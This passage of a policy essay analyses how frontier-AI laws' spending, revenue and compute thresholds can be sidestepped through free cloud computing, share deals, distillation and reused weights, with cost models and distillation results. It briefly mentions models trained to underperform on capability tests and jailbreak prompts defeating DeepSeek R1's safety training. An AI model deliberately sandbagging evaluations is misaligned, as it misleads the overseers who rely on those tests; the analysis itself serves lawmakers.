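Development expenditures are "amounts paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company's accountants or tax advisers treat them. If a laboratory buys $1 billion of chips for training, the whole price appears to count when it pays, even though its accounts would spread the cost over several years. The list does not include running finished models for customers, so a company that uses the same machines for both training and serving customers would have to divide the cost.

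"Incurred" covers a bill that the developer owes but has not yet paid, so a cloud company can't keep a developer below the threshold simply by letting it pay later. Free computing creates no bill for the developer. The cloud company spends money on electricity and machines to provide it, but those costs don't count if the company is not an affiliate of the developer. Although the definition of expenditures doesn't specify who must have paid, the definition of each tier counts only amounts incurred by the developer and its affiliates.

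Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model over 36 months, during which it earns $60 million in revenue, spends $600 million in cash on development and receives $700 million of free computing from an unaffiliated cloud company. It meets the revenue condition, but it is outside the large tier because it paid or incurred only $600 million. The resources used in development had a market value of $1.3 billion, so a test based on market value with the same threshold would put it in that tier. The laboratory would still have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

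In this example, $700 million of free computing could amount to about 255 million H100-hours at $2.74 per hour, enough for 3.7 × 10^26 operations.

But a value test would first have to establish that the computing was worth $700 million. Cloud companies often state credits at list prices. IntuitionLabs reports that Google Cloud's list price for an H100 was about $11.06 an hour, and at that rate $700 million of credits buys 63 million hours. At the transaction index price, those hours are worth about $173 million. The laboratory's total would then be $773 million, which is outside the tier even under a value test. A rule that accepted the face value of credits would overstate what some start-ups had received.

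Regulators could do little to fix a gap in the bill. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise the revenue, spending and computing thresholds but not lower them. The bill's list of required and permitted regulations includes none on how to value expenditures. If laboratories came to rely on free computing, Congress would have to change the definition.

### Computing exchanged for shares

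Cloud companies often want shares in a laboratory in return for computing, and computing exchanged for shares is not a gift. The bill does not mention payment in shares. In ordinary legal usage, though, "paid" need not mean paid in cash. American tax law, which uses the phrase "paid or incurred" throughout, generally lets a company that pays a supplier in its own shares treat their market value as the amount paid.

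Under American accounting standards, a company that gives a supplier shares for goods or services records a cost, as it would if it had paid cash, and generally measures that cost by the fair value of the shares when it grants them. International standards use the value of the goods or services received if the company can measure it reliably. The FRONTIER Act adopts neither set of standards, but a developer would find it hard to argue that it had incurred no cost when its own accounts showed one.

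For the laboratory in the example, the result depends on the form of the deal.

| How the laboratory obtains the $700 million of computing | Probable amount paid or incurred, including $600 million in cash | Large tier |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company gives it free | $600 million | Outside |
| The laboratory gives shares worth $700 million | $1.3 billion | Inside |
| The laboratory gives shares worth $350 million | $950 million | Outside, if the shares set the value |
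| The cloud company buys $700 million of shares for cash, and the laboratory spends the cash on its computing | $1.3 billion | Inside |

The shares might be worth only $350 million because the credits carry an inflated list price, or because the cloud company expects to gain a long-term customer. Shares in a private company have no public price, so a valuer can honestly reach a lower figure. Under the international approach, the accounts would use the value of the computing instead, which might put the laboratory inside the tier.

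The two sides could also try to keep the shares out of the calculation. A cloud company might buy shares for cash at a generous price and provide free credits under a separate contract signed the same day. Accountants generally treat contracts negotiated together as one arrangement and divide the total value between its parts, and a regulator would have good grounds to do the same. Credits offered to any start-up, with no shares involved, would be much easier to defend as free.

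It is also unclear when the bill would count computing paid for with shares. If a laboratory issues shares today for five years of computing, its accounts would normally record the cost as it uses the computing. Because the bill ignores accounting treatment, the whole value may count on the day the laboratory hands over the shares. That value would then drop out of the calculation 36 months later, when the laboratory might still be using the computing.

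### The $500 million revenue line

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have only one money test, which is revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts use nearly the same words. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical". That is true of the revenue threshold, but Illinois defines a developer differently.

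Free computing does not change a laboratory's revenue. Investors' money is not revenue either, because the company gives shares in return. A laboratory could therefore raise $3 billion, train a leading model and still be far below the revenue threshold. At $2.74 per chip-hour, $3 billion buys about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, sixteen times the states' compute threshold. The laboratory would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a short report and file incident notices, but it would not have to publish or follow a safety framework.

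In New York, the revenue threshold also determines who can be fined. The amended Act lets the attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them. Only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

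Using the previous calendar year's revenue delays the duties for a fast-growing company. If a laboratory earns $450 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate its tiers on the first day of every month. The revenue condition for its large tier is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, which is a thirtieth of the states' threshold. A laboratory with $3 billion of spending and $60 million of revenue over those three years would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws, and with no revenue it would be large under neither.

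*More on SB 53*, a critical post in the newsletter Out of Control from before the California bill passed, acknowledged a practical case for sparing smaller companies, since compliance is expensive, but argued that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The revenue threshold also covers companies with no particular interest in AI, because it counts revenue from everything they sell. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Few of them will ever train a frontier model, but a bank or retailer that did would owe the full duties from its first model, while a specialist laboratory with no sales would not.

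The same post warned that thresholds of this kind can favour large buyers that outsource the regulated work to smaller, exempt companies. A large company could pay a start-up to train a frontier model and then license it. If it paid the start-up $600 million in a year, the start-up's revenue would exceed the $500 million threshold. If it instead supplied $600 million of computing and bought shares, the start-up's revenue might be close to zero.

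Some exchanges of computing still produce revenue. Under American accounting standards, a company that sells something for a non-cash payment generally records revenue equal to the fair value of what it receives. A laboratory that licensed its model to a cloud company in return for $600 million of computing would therefore record about $600 million in revenue and could cross the states' revenue threshold without receiving any cash. New York's definitions do not include "gross revenues", so a developer could argue that barter doesn't count, but accounting practice would not support that argument.

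### Anthropic's proposed scope

The AI company Anthropic (2026) proposed a test in June that would include well-funded laboratories with few sales. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the federal government, would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developers earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

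The framework would cover the laboratory that raised $3 billion in any year when it spent more than $1 billion on research and development, even if it had no revenue. It would exclude most retailers and banks, because it counts only revenue from AI. But it gives no method for separating that revenue when a company adds AI to an existing product. Anthropic's shorter statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, refers to "AI-related revenue", which could be broader.

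Anthropic also argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. If Congress followed that advice, a weaker federal law would leave the states' $500 million threshold in force.

The June framework does not define "spend". The word ordinarily excludes free computing, as the FRONTIER Act's definition does. Anthropic's figure is also about three times the Act's on an annual basis, since the Act's $1 billion over 36 months is about $333 million a year. A laboratory that spent $500 million and earned $20 million a year would be in the FRONTIER Act's large tier but outside Anthropic's scope. It would remain outside that scope even if a cloud company also gave it $600 million of computing a year, bringing the resources it used to $1.1 billion.

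## Theory of why a line invites rearrangement

The laboratory in the last example used $1.1 billion of resources a year but paid for only $500 million of them, so it stayed outside Anthropic's proposed scope. A developer can get into that position without thinking about the law, if a cloud company happens to offer it free computing. Whether it would do so on purpose depends on the costs of crossing a threshold and of staying below it.

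### A model of the choice

Suppose a law applies to any developer that spends more than a threshold T in a year, and a developer wants to spend S, which is more than T. It can spend S and bear the compliance cost C, which includes staff, audits, delays and the risk of fines. Or it can spend only T and lose L, the profit that the extra resources would have earned. It crosses the threshold if L is greater than C.

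In-kind provision adds a third choice. The developer spends T, and another company supplies the rest as computing time or model weights. The developer gets the model it wanted, so it avoids L but pays K, which consists of legal fees, the cost of depending on a provider that may later change its terms, and any shares it gives up beyond the value of what it receives. Shares worth as much as the computing add nothing to K, because the developer would otherwise have spent that value in cash. The developer now picks the smallest of C, L and K.

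As an example, let T be $1 billion a year, the figure that *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses in its sample text for a law. A company that has to cut spending drops its least useful projects first, so let L grow with the square of the gap between S and T, from $10 million for a gap of $100 million to $90 million for a gap of $300 million. Let K be $2 million in fees plus 2% of the value supplied. These amounts are illustrative.

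A developer that wants to spend $1.3 billion would lose $90 million by limiting its spending to stay below the threshold. If compliance costs $10 million, it complies. If a provider then offers to supply the extra $300 million in kind, K is $8 million, which is less than the cost of compliance, so the developer stays below the threshold.

| Compliance cost | Developers that stay below, without in-kind provision | Developers that stay below, with in-kind provision |
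|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Those wanting to spend up to $1.04 billion | Up to $1.04 billion |
| $10 million | Up to $1.1 billion | Up to $1.4 billion |
| $200 million | Up to $1.45 billion | Up to $10.9 billion |

Without in-kind provision, only developers fairly close to the threshold hold back, because L rises steeply with the gap. K rises slowly, so in-kind provision lets developers that would otherwise be far above the threshold stay below it too. Few providers would give anyone $9.9 billion of computing, so when compliance is very expensive, the provider's budget would probably set the limit.

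A compute threshold works in much the same way, except that free computing doesn't help a developer stay below it. The developer needs distillation or shared weights instead, and K includes any loss in the quality of the model. K can also be negative, because these methods save money. Ball made a related point in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in 2024. Companies generally want to grow, so a threshold based on size, like those for banks, works against their wishes. But they already want to cut the cost of computing power, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so. A regulator that finds many distilled models just below a compute threshold therefore can't conclude that the threshold is the reason.

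### Light duties and heavy ones

In the example, in-kind provision makes no difference when compliance costs $2 million. For a large laboratory, the cost of having to publish a safety framework is probably in that range. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already adopted such policies voluntarily.

Other duties would cost far more. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear power, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from an advocacy group, proposes oversight between these extremes. Federal examiners would test each developer's models against binding standards, and senior officials could halt development or a release for 72 hours, or longer if they went to court.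 Delaying a leading model by a few weeks could cost its developer much more than the legal fees for a joint project with a partner. If a rule bans a model, C is the model's whole value.

The model therefore predicts little rearrangement around publication duties and much more around licences, blocking powers and bans. This is only a prediction. The closest measurements come from taxes, where economists have counted the firms that bunch below thresholds.

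Heim and Koessler reached a similar recommendation by different reasoning. Training compute correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with its abilities, and its abilities with risk, but all three correlations are imperfect. They therefore argued that lawmakers should attach less burdensome and less final duties to crude measures such as compute, and stricter ones to measures closer to the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that a compute threshold should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A second reason to keep duties on crude measures light is that heavy ones reward developers for changing the measured figure.

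Lawmakers who want heavy duties can make it easier to leave the regulated group, because a developer that expects to leave within months has less reason to avoid entering. Heim and Koessler would let a company drop its precautions once tests show that its model is safe, and the EU lets developers rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

More developers will face the choice each year if the thresholds stay where they are. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a median estimate of 81 models exceeding 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI of more than 200 notable models by 2030. Many of the newcomers will probably be smaller companies than today's leaders, so a fixed compliance cost will take a larger share of their budgets.

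### "And" tests and "or" tests

Many laws combine several thresholds. If the duties apply only to developers that exceed all of them, a developer can escape by staying below one, and it will choose the easiest. If exceeding any one is enough, it must stay below them all to escape.

Suppose complying with a rule would cost a developer $50 million. Staying below a compute threshold would cost it $60 million, mostly because its model would be worse. It could stay below a revenue threshold for $30 million by delaying sales, or below a spending threshold for $8 million by taking free computing.

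| How the tests combine | Example | Cheapest escape |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue and spending | FRONTIER Act, large tier | $8 million |
| Compute and revenue | California, New York and Illinois, large developers | $30 million |
| Compute and (revenue or spending) | Anthropic's framework | $38 million |
| Compute or spending | Illinois's SB 3444, if its cost test counts payments | $60 million to $68 million |

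Complying is cheaper than escaping only under the last structure. The cost of escaping it is a range because one arrangement may avoid both tests, since distillation reduces both operations and spending. ARI's blueprint applies only to developers that reach both 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training spending, so a developer could escape it for $8 million, although its duties are among the heaviest.

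California's SB 1047 changed from one structure to the other as it went through the legislature. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), the version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing that one could expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test and required a model to meet both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost condition. The May version could therefore cover capable models that took less computing to train, while the final one was meant to avoid covering cheap models as computing prices fell.

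Even the May version might have missed a distilled model. Its second test was based on the performance one could expect from the amount of computing used, and the model's developer could argue that nobody would expect much from 8 × 10^24 operations. A test of actual performance would rule out that argument. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of compute thresholds, suggested also covering models with "similar capabilities", but admitted that this was a bit of a fudge.

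An "or" test covers more companies that pose little danger than an "and" test does. A spending threshold on its own would cover a firm that spends heavily on many small models, and a compute threshold on its own would eventually cover modest laboratories. Legislators usually choose "and" to spare such firms, which makes the law easier to escape.

### Whether compute is worth counting

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter. Regulators would use the threshold to identify which models need attention and to require companies to test them, and the test results would then determine what precautions to take. They point to regulators in other fields who work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a fuller risk assessment. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly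 users in the Union to assess systemic risks.

They also argue that the alternatives are easier to manipulate. A developer can delete weights that contribute little to a model, which lowers the number of weights without necessarily weakening it. It can also train a model to score badly on a known test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that the relationship between the two is changing quickly. Hooker's evidence came largely from a public leaderboard of open models. In about two years, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from 38.59% to 77.15%. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

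This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because a model's number of weights does not determine its training compute. By the usual formula of six operations per weight per token, an 8-billion-weight model takes as many operations to train as a 176-billion-weight model if it is trained on 22 times as much text. The comparison also sets newer models against older ones, so it does not separate the effect of better methods from that of smaller size.

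Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy team in 2025, gives a stronger example. OpenAI's o1 probably began as GPT-4o and then went through reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through problems at length before answering. This probably took less than a tenth of the computing used for pre-training. After that training, and with more time to think, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. A threshold that counts all operations equally doesn't reflect how much more reasoning training can add per operation. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, add a tenth for reasoning and finish at 9.9 × 10^25, just below the American thresholds.

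A developer can also move computing from training to use, because no existing threshold counts the computing a model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing on each answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. On that estimate, a model that would have needed 10^27 operations to train could need only 10^25. This would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it might suit a company that asks a few very valuable questions, especially if a cloud company paid for the answers.

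Hooker's clearest example of a threshold that invites rearrangement comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker pointed out that a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. The model might still be able to work with biological sequences.

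Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold used as a filter doesn't have to measure risk accurately if a better test follows. Epoch AI largely agrees, since the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that use the most computing. This is a good defence if regulators mainly want to see the leading models first. It is less convincing if they also want to catch a partner's model that is nearly as capable, because a model that never reaches the filter won't be sent on for testing.

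Another defence, from Transformer, is that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model is very unlikely to lie to the government about it. That may be true, but a company can use in-kind provision without lying. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies may find "creative ways" to account for computing, and it reports suggestions that regulators monitor use below the threshold to detect firms that split or outsource their training runs.

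Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one reset each year to a set percentile of newly released models, and would combine several measures in one index. A developer could not stop just short of the threshold, because it would depend on models that other companies had yet to release. Lowering one measure would also help the developer less if the index included several. But a developer might not know before training whether the law would apply to it, and Heim and Koessler count early certainty among the main advantages of using compute as the measure.

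### Regulating firms by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose moving the threshold from the model to the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the group of leading firms changes more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would need to revise the threshold less often. Regulators would also not need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

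They ask how a compute threshold would deal with automated research. Suppose a developer uses a regulated model to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The new model's abilities come partly from the regulated model, but its compute total includes none of the computing used for the regulated one. If a company shared such a design with a partner, it would be making a gift in kind that would not appear in any count of operations. A company-wide spending threshold would cover the developer in their example, but not the partner.

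A developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American law has dealt with this before. Courts can sometimes look past a company to its owners, labour law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators apply tests of common control. They add that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice.

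Their reply is persuasive about splitting, because the money is still on the books of some related company and a regulator can add it up. It is much less persuasive about gifts from an unrelated company. The recipient has not "spent" the value of free computing, and the tests they cite depend on common ownership or control, which a cloud provider with a small stake may not have. A regulator would probably notice a laboratory with a leading model and a modest budget, since there are so few leading models, but under their sample text it would have no power to act.

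### Triggers based on capability

Another proposal is to regulate any model that can do certain dangerous things, however its developer made it. In-kind provision would not get around such a rule, because a distilled model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be covered whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capability and update it regularly. ARI would start with compute and spending thresholds and adopt a capability-based definition later.

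Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a threshold based on test results would give developers a reason not to investigate their own models. They consider this especially harmful because the public relies on developers' own research to learn what the newest models can do. Staying below the threshold would cost almost nothing, because a developer could skip a test and save the money. A developer that did run tests could choose easy ones, as Heim and Koessler warn, and some models might deliberately underperform. Test results also come too late for rules that apply from the start of training.

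Much of the objection disappears if the government chooses the models and runs the tests, since a developer would then gain nothing by staying ignorant. But no agency can examine every new model. Transformer warned that universal testing would mean thousands of evaluations, mostly of harmless models, at a cost many start-ups could not afford. The government therefore needs a way to select which models to test, and the usual candidate is compute.

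If strict duties apply only to models that cross a compute threshold and then show dangerous abilities, a developer that stays below the threshold also escapes the capability test. The EU avoids this because the Commission can designate a capable model below its threshold. Erben and colleagues suggested that regulators could look for candidates among models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

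### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which set a precise test in advance, from standards, which state an aim and leave somebody to judge each case. Biden's executive order contained one of each, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. Its general definition was a standard that covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Until the Department of Commerce could write technical conditions, the order applied a rule, a threshold of 10^26 operations.

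A rule with a numerical threshold is easy to apply because a developer can work out its total before renting any chips. The developer can just as easily plan a training run that ends at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26. A standard gives no number to aim below, but a developer may need lawyers and months of argument to find out whether it is covered. As an extreme example, ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Developers who don't know the criteria can't plan to avoid them or to meet them.

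A general anti-avoidance clause, like those long used in tax law, combines the two approaches. It would keep the threshold but let a regulator count resources that a developer arranged to receive in kind mainly to stay below it. The developer in the earlier example wanted to spend $1.3 billion and could rearrange for $8 million. Suppose it thinks there is a 25% chance that the regulator will apply the clause and make it comply anyway. If compliance costs $10 million, rearranging now has an expected cost of $10.5 million, so the developer complies from the start. If compliance costs $200 million, rearranging has an expected cost of only $58 million, so the developer rearranges.

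The clause therefore needs a penalty when the duties are heavy. With a fine of $150 million on top of the compliance cost, rearranging would have an expected cost of $95.5 million. The developer would then do better to spend only $1 billion, which loses it $90 million.

An uncertain clause also burdens companies that have done nothing to avoid the law. A start-up that takes free computing because it is short of cash might have to prove its motive years later, and some start-ups would turn down help rather than take that risk. Lawmakers could exempt small amounts, but that would create another threshold. Valuing the help at market price removes the question of motive but leaves the other routes open.

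In the United States, a federal agency would have trouble filling the gap on its own. Until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. On that basis, a court in 2011 upheld a Department of Energy rule that counted motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", although manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was too powerful. A court would now decide for itself which reading was better, so an agency that read "amounts paid or incurred" to include free computing would have to persuade it that Congress meant this. Congress could prevent the dispute by expressly giving the agency power to define the term.

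## Experiments on distillation and reused weights

A developer that uses distillation or shared weights to stay below a compute threshold may end up with a worse model, so the arrangement makes sense only if the drop in quality is small. Engineers have measured this drop many times, almost always because they wanted cheaper models, not because of any law. Their results show roughly how much capability a developer can acquire without performing the computation that first produced it.

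### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, throws away the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token the teacher wrote. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so it can use any model it can query as the teacher.

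The teacher's own probabilities contain more information than its text. Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with 90% on Canberra, 8% on Sydney and almost nothing on any other word. The saved answer contains only "Canberra". A student trained on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than Tuesday. Training then minimises, for each token,

L = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

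where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Commercial services rarely give customers the full set, so this method mostly suits a company that owns the teacher, holds its weights or has a partner willing to supply the numbers.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers. The teacher computes the probabilities it would have given at every token of each answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A student trained only on the teacher's answers isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher didn't make them. On-policy distillation provides that training, but the teacher has to run throughout.

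The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares this method with reinforcement learning, using a student with 8 billion weights. After learning from saved answers, the student solved 55.0% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800.

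### High scores from few operations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a model that reasons at length before answering, describes one of the best-documented tests of distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples each. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were worked solutions that an intermediate version of R1 had written, mostly in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It did not use reinforcement learning on the six models.

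| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
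| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning and no teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The last row gives the fairest comparison, because DeepSeek started from the same 32-billion-weight base model and trained it by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. At 512 attempted answers per step, that training used over 5 million answers. The distilled model was trained on about 800,000 and scored higher on every test, by nearly 26 points on AIME.

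Creating the training examples and fine-tuning the 32-billion-weight student on them took less than a thousandth of the EU's computing threshold and about a ten-thousandth of the American states' threshold. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so by the usual formula of six operations per weight per token, two or three passes through them took roughly 2 × 10^21 operations. Creating the examples took DeepSeek 5,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that adds about 7 × 10^21 operations.

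But the student started from an already trained model. Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies up to 3.5 × 10^24 operations for the 32-billion-weight base, nearly 400 times as many as DeepSeek added. The experiment therefore combines distillation with reused weights, so it shows what a teacher can add to a good open model but not what the same 800,000 examples would do for an untrained one.

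Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They drew most of their final set of 1,000 from these. The final set covered 50 subjects and was weighted towards questions that had needed long reasoning.

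Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about 7 chip-hours, or $19 at October's average transaction price, and roughly 10^19 operations. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before the training and 15 after it. It solved 17 when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, which made it check its work. The Gemini teacher solved 18.

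The result does not show that $19 buys most of Gemini's ability. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the training set to be correct, and training on all 59,000 examples gave little further gain, so the student probably already had most of the mathematics it needed from its original training and learned from the examples to reason for longer. Training on randomly chosen examples also worked much worse than training on carefully selected ones, so part of the result comes from the researchers' work on the data. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, which trained on 800 times as many examples, solved a good deal more of the problems in the same competition.

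These results changed opinion about imitation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' replies, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and barely improved on tasks that their training data didn't cover. Later models learned from long solutions that show each step instead of ordinary chat answers, and the 2023 doubts no longer hold in subjects with checkable answers.

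### Who performs the operations

A student's low total can hide a great deal of computing elsewhere. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this with teachers and students of between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained the students from scratch on the teachers' probabilities, which removes the reused weights that complicate the other experiments. They approximate the full cost as

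operations ≈ 3F(student) × D + F(teacher) × D + 3F(teacher) × D′

where F is the number of operations a model needs to read one token, roughly twice its number of weights. D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D′ is the number the teacher trained on. From left to right, the terms are the student's training, the running of the teacher to produce probabilities, and the teacher's own training.

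A student model with 10 billion weights might train on 10 trillion tokens, and its teacher, with 100 billion weights, might have trained on 15 trillion.

| What the total includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10^23 |
| Plus running the teacher | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Plus the teacher's training | 1.16 × 10^25 |

One student model can have three different compute totals, and the largest is 19 times the smallest. Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has over three times as many weights. Only the largest total is above the EU's threshold, and it includes the teacher's training, which the European Commission doesn't count.

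Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation uses computing more efficiently than ordinary training only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses. Even then, the advantage holds only up to a certain amount of computing, which rises with the student's size. A developer that has to train a teacher just to make one student would do better to train the student directly. The researchers remark that this is unsurprising, since otherwise fitting the data indirectly would beat fitting it directly.

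For a single student, distillation moves computing from the student's total to the teacher's without reducing the overall amount. A laboratory that has already trained a teacher can let a partner use it at little cost to itself, and the partner's count of operations then leaves out most of the computing that went into the student. The laboratory can also keep the teacher in-house and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos describe this plan, as does Harned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

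The compute involved varies widely in real cases. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training compute, though phi-4 is known for using an unusually large amount of such data.

### What students fail to inherit

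A student usually picks up methods better than knowledge. DeepSeek's smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on competition mathematics but only 26% on programming. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, guessing gets about 25%. The teacher, R1, scored 46.5 points above that level, the 32-billion-weight student 37 points above, and the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, less than 9. The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models that did not reason at length, on the AIME mathematics competition but lost to both on science and programming, so its mathematics scores alone greatly overstate its overall ability.

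Busbridge and colleagues found a "capacity gap" in distillation, where the student improves for a while as the teacher improves, then gets worse because the teacher's probabilities become too hard for it to reproduce. Access to the best model in the world may therefore help a small start-up less than access to a middling one. The largest students in this study had 12.6 billion weights, so it does not show where the gap begins for students of several hundred billion.

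Distillation is also better for catching up with the best models than for surpassing them. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Busbridge and colleagues observed students outperforming their teachers in a few cases, and DeepSeek thought that reinforcement learning after distillation could have improved its students substantially. But that extra training would add to the student's computing total.

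Transferring a model's weights doesn't transfer the safeguards that run outside the model either. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of prompts designed to defeat its safety training, but to only 4.3% with the separate filtering system that DeepSeek runs around the model. Anybody who downloads R1's public weights gets the model without the filter, and DeepSeek advises companies that use open models to add their own controls. A laboratory that gives its weights to a partner that falls below a rule's threshold may therefore pass on nearly all of the model's capability and much less of its protection.

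### Building on another company's weights

Some training stages add more capability per operation than others, which affects the value of shared weights. DeepSeek first trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much computing as pre-training the base model. It also argues that if OpenAI had used the computing behind o1's reasoning training for more pre-training of GPT-4o, the scores would barely have changed. These gains depend on a strong base model, so a company that receives one can skip pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing, and use its whole budget for the reasoning training that adds the most capability.

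Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, did roughly this to build Composer 2, a model for writing software (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). It compared several base models on coding knowledge and on how fast they would run, and chose Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are active for any one token. Cursor continued pre-training the model on a large body of text, mostly code, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of Cursor's own software.

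The continued pre-training affected the results of the reinforcement learning that followed. Cursor gave versions of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pre-training, then the same reinforcement learning, and the versions that predicted code better also ended up with higher rewards.

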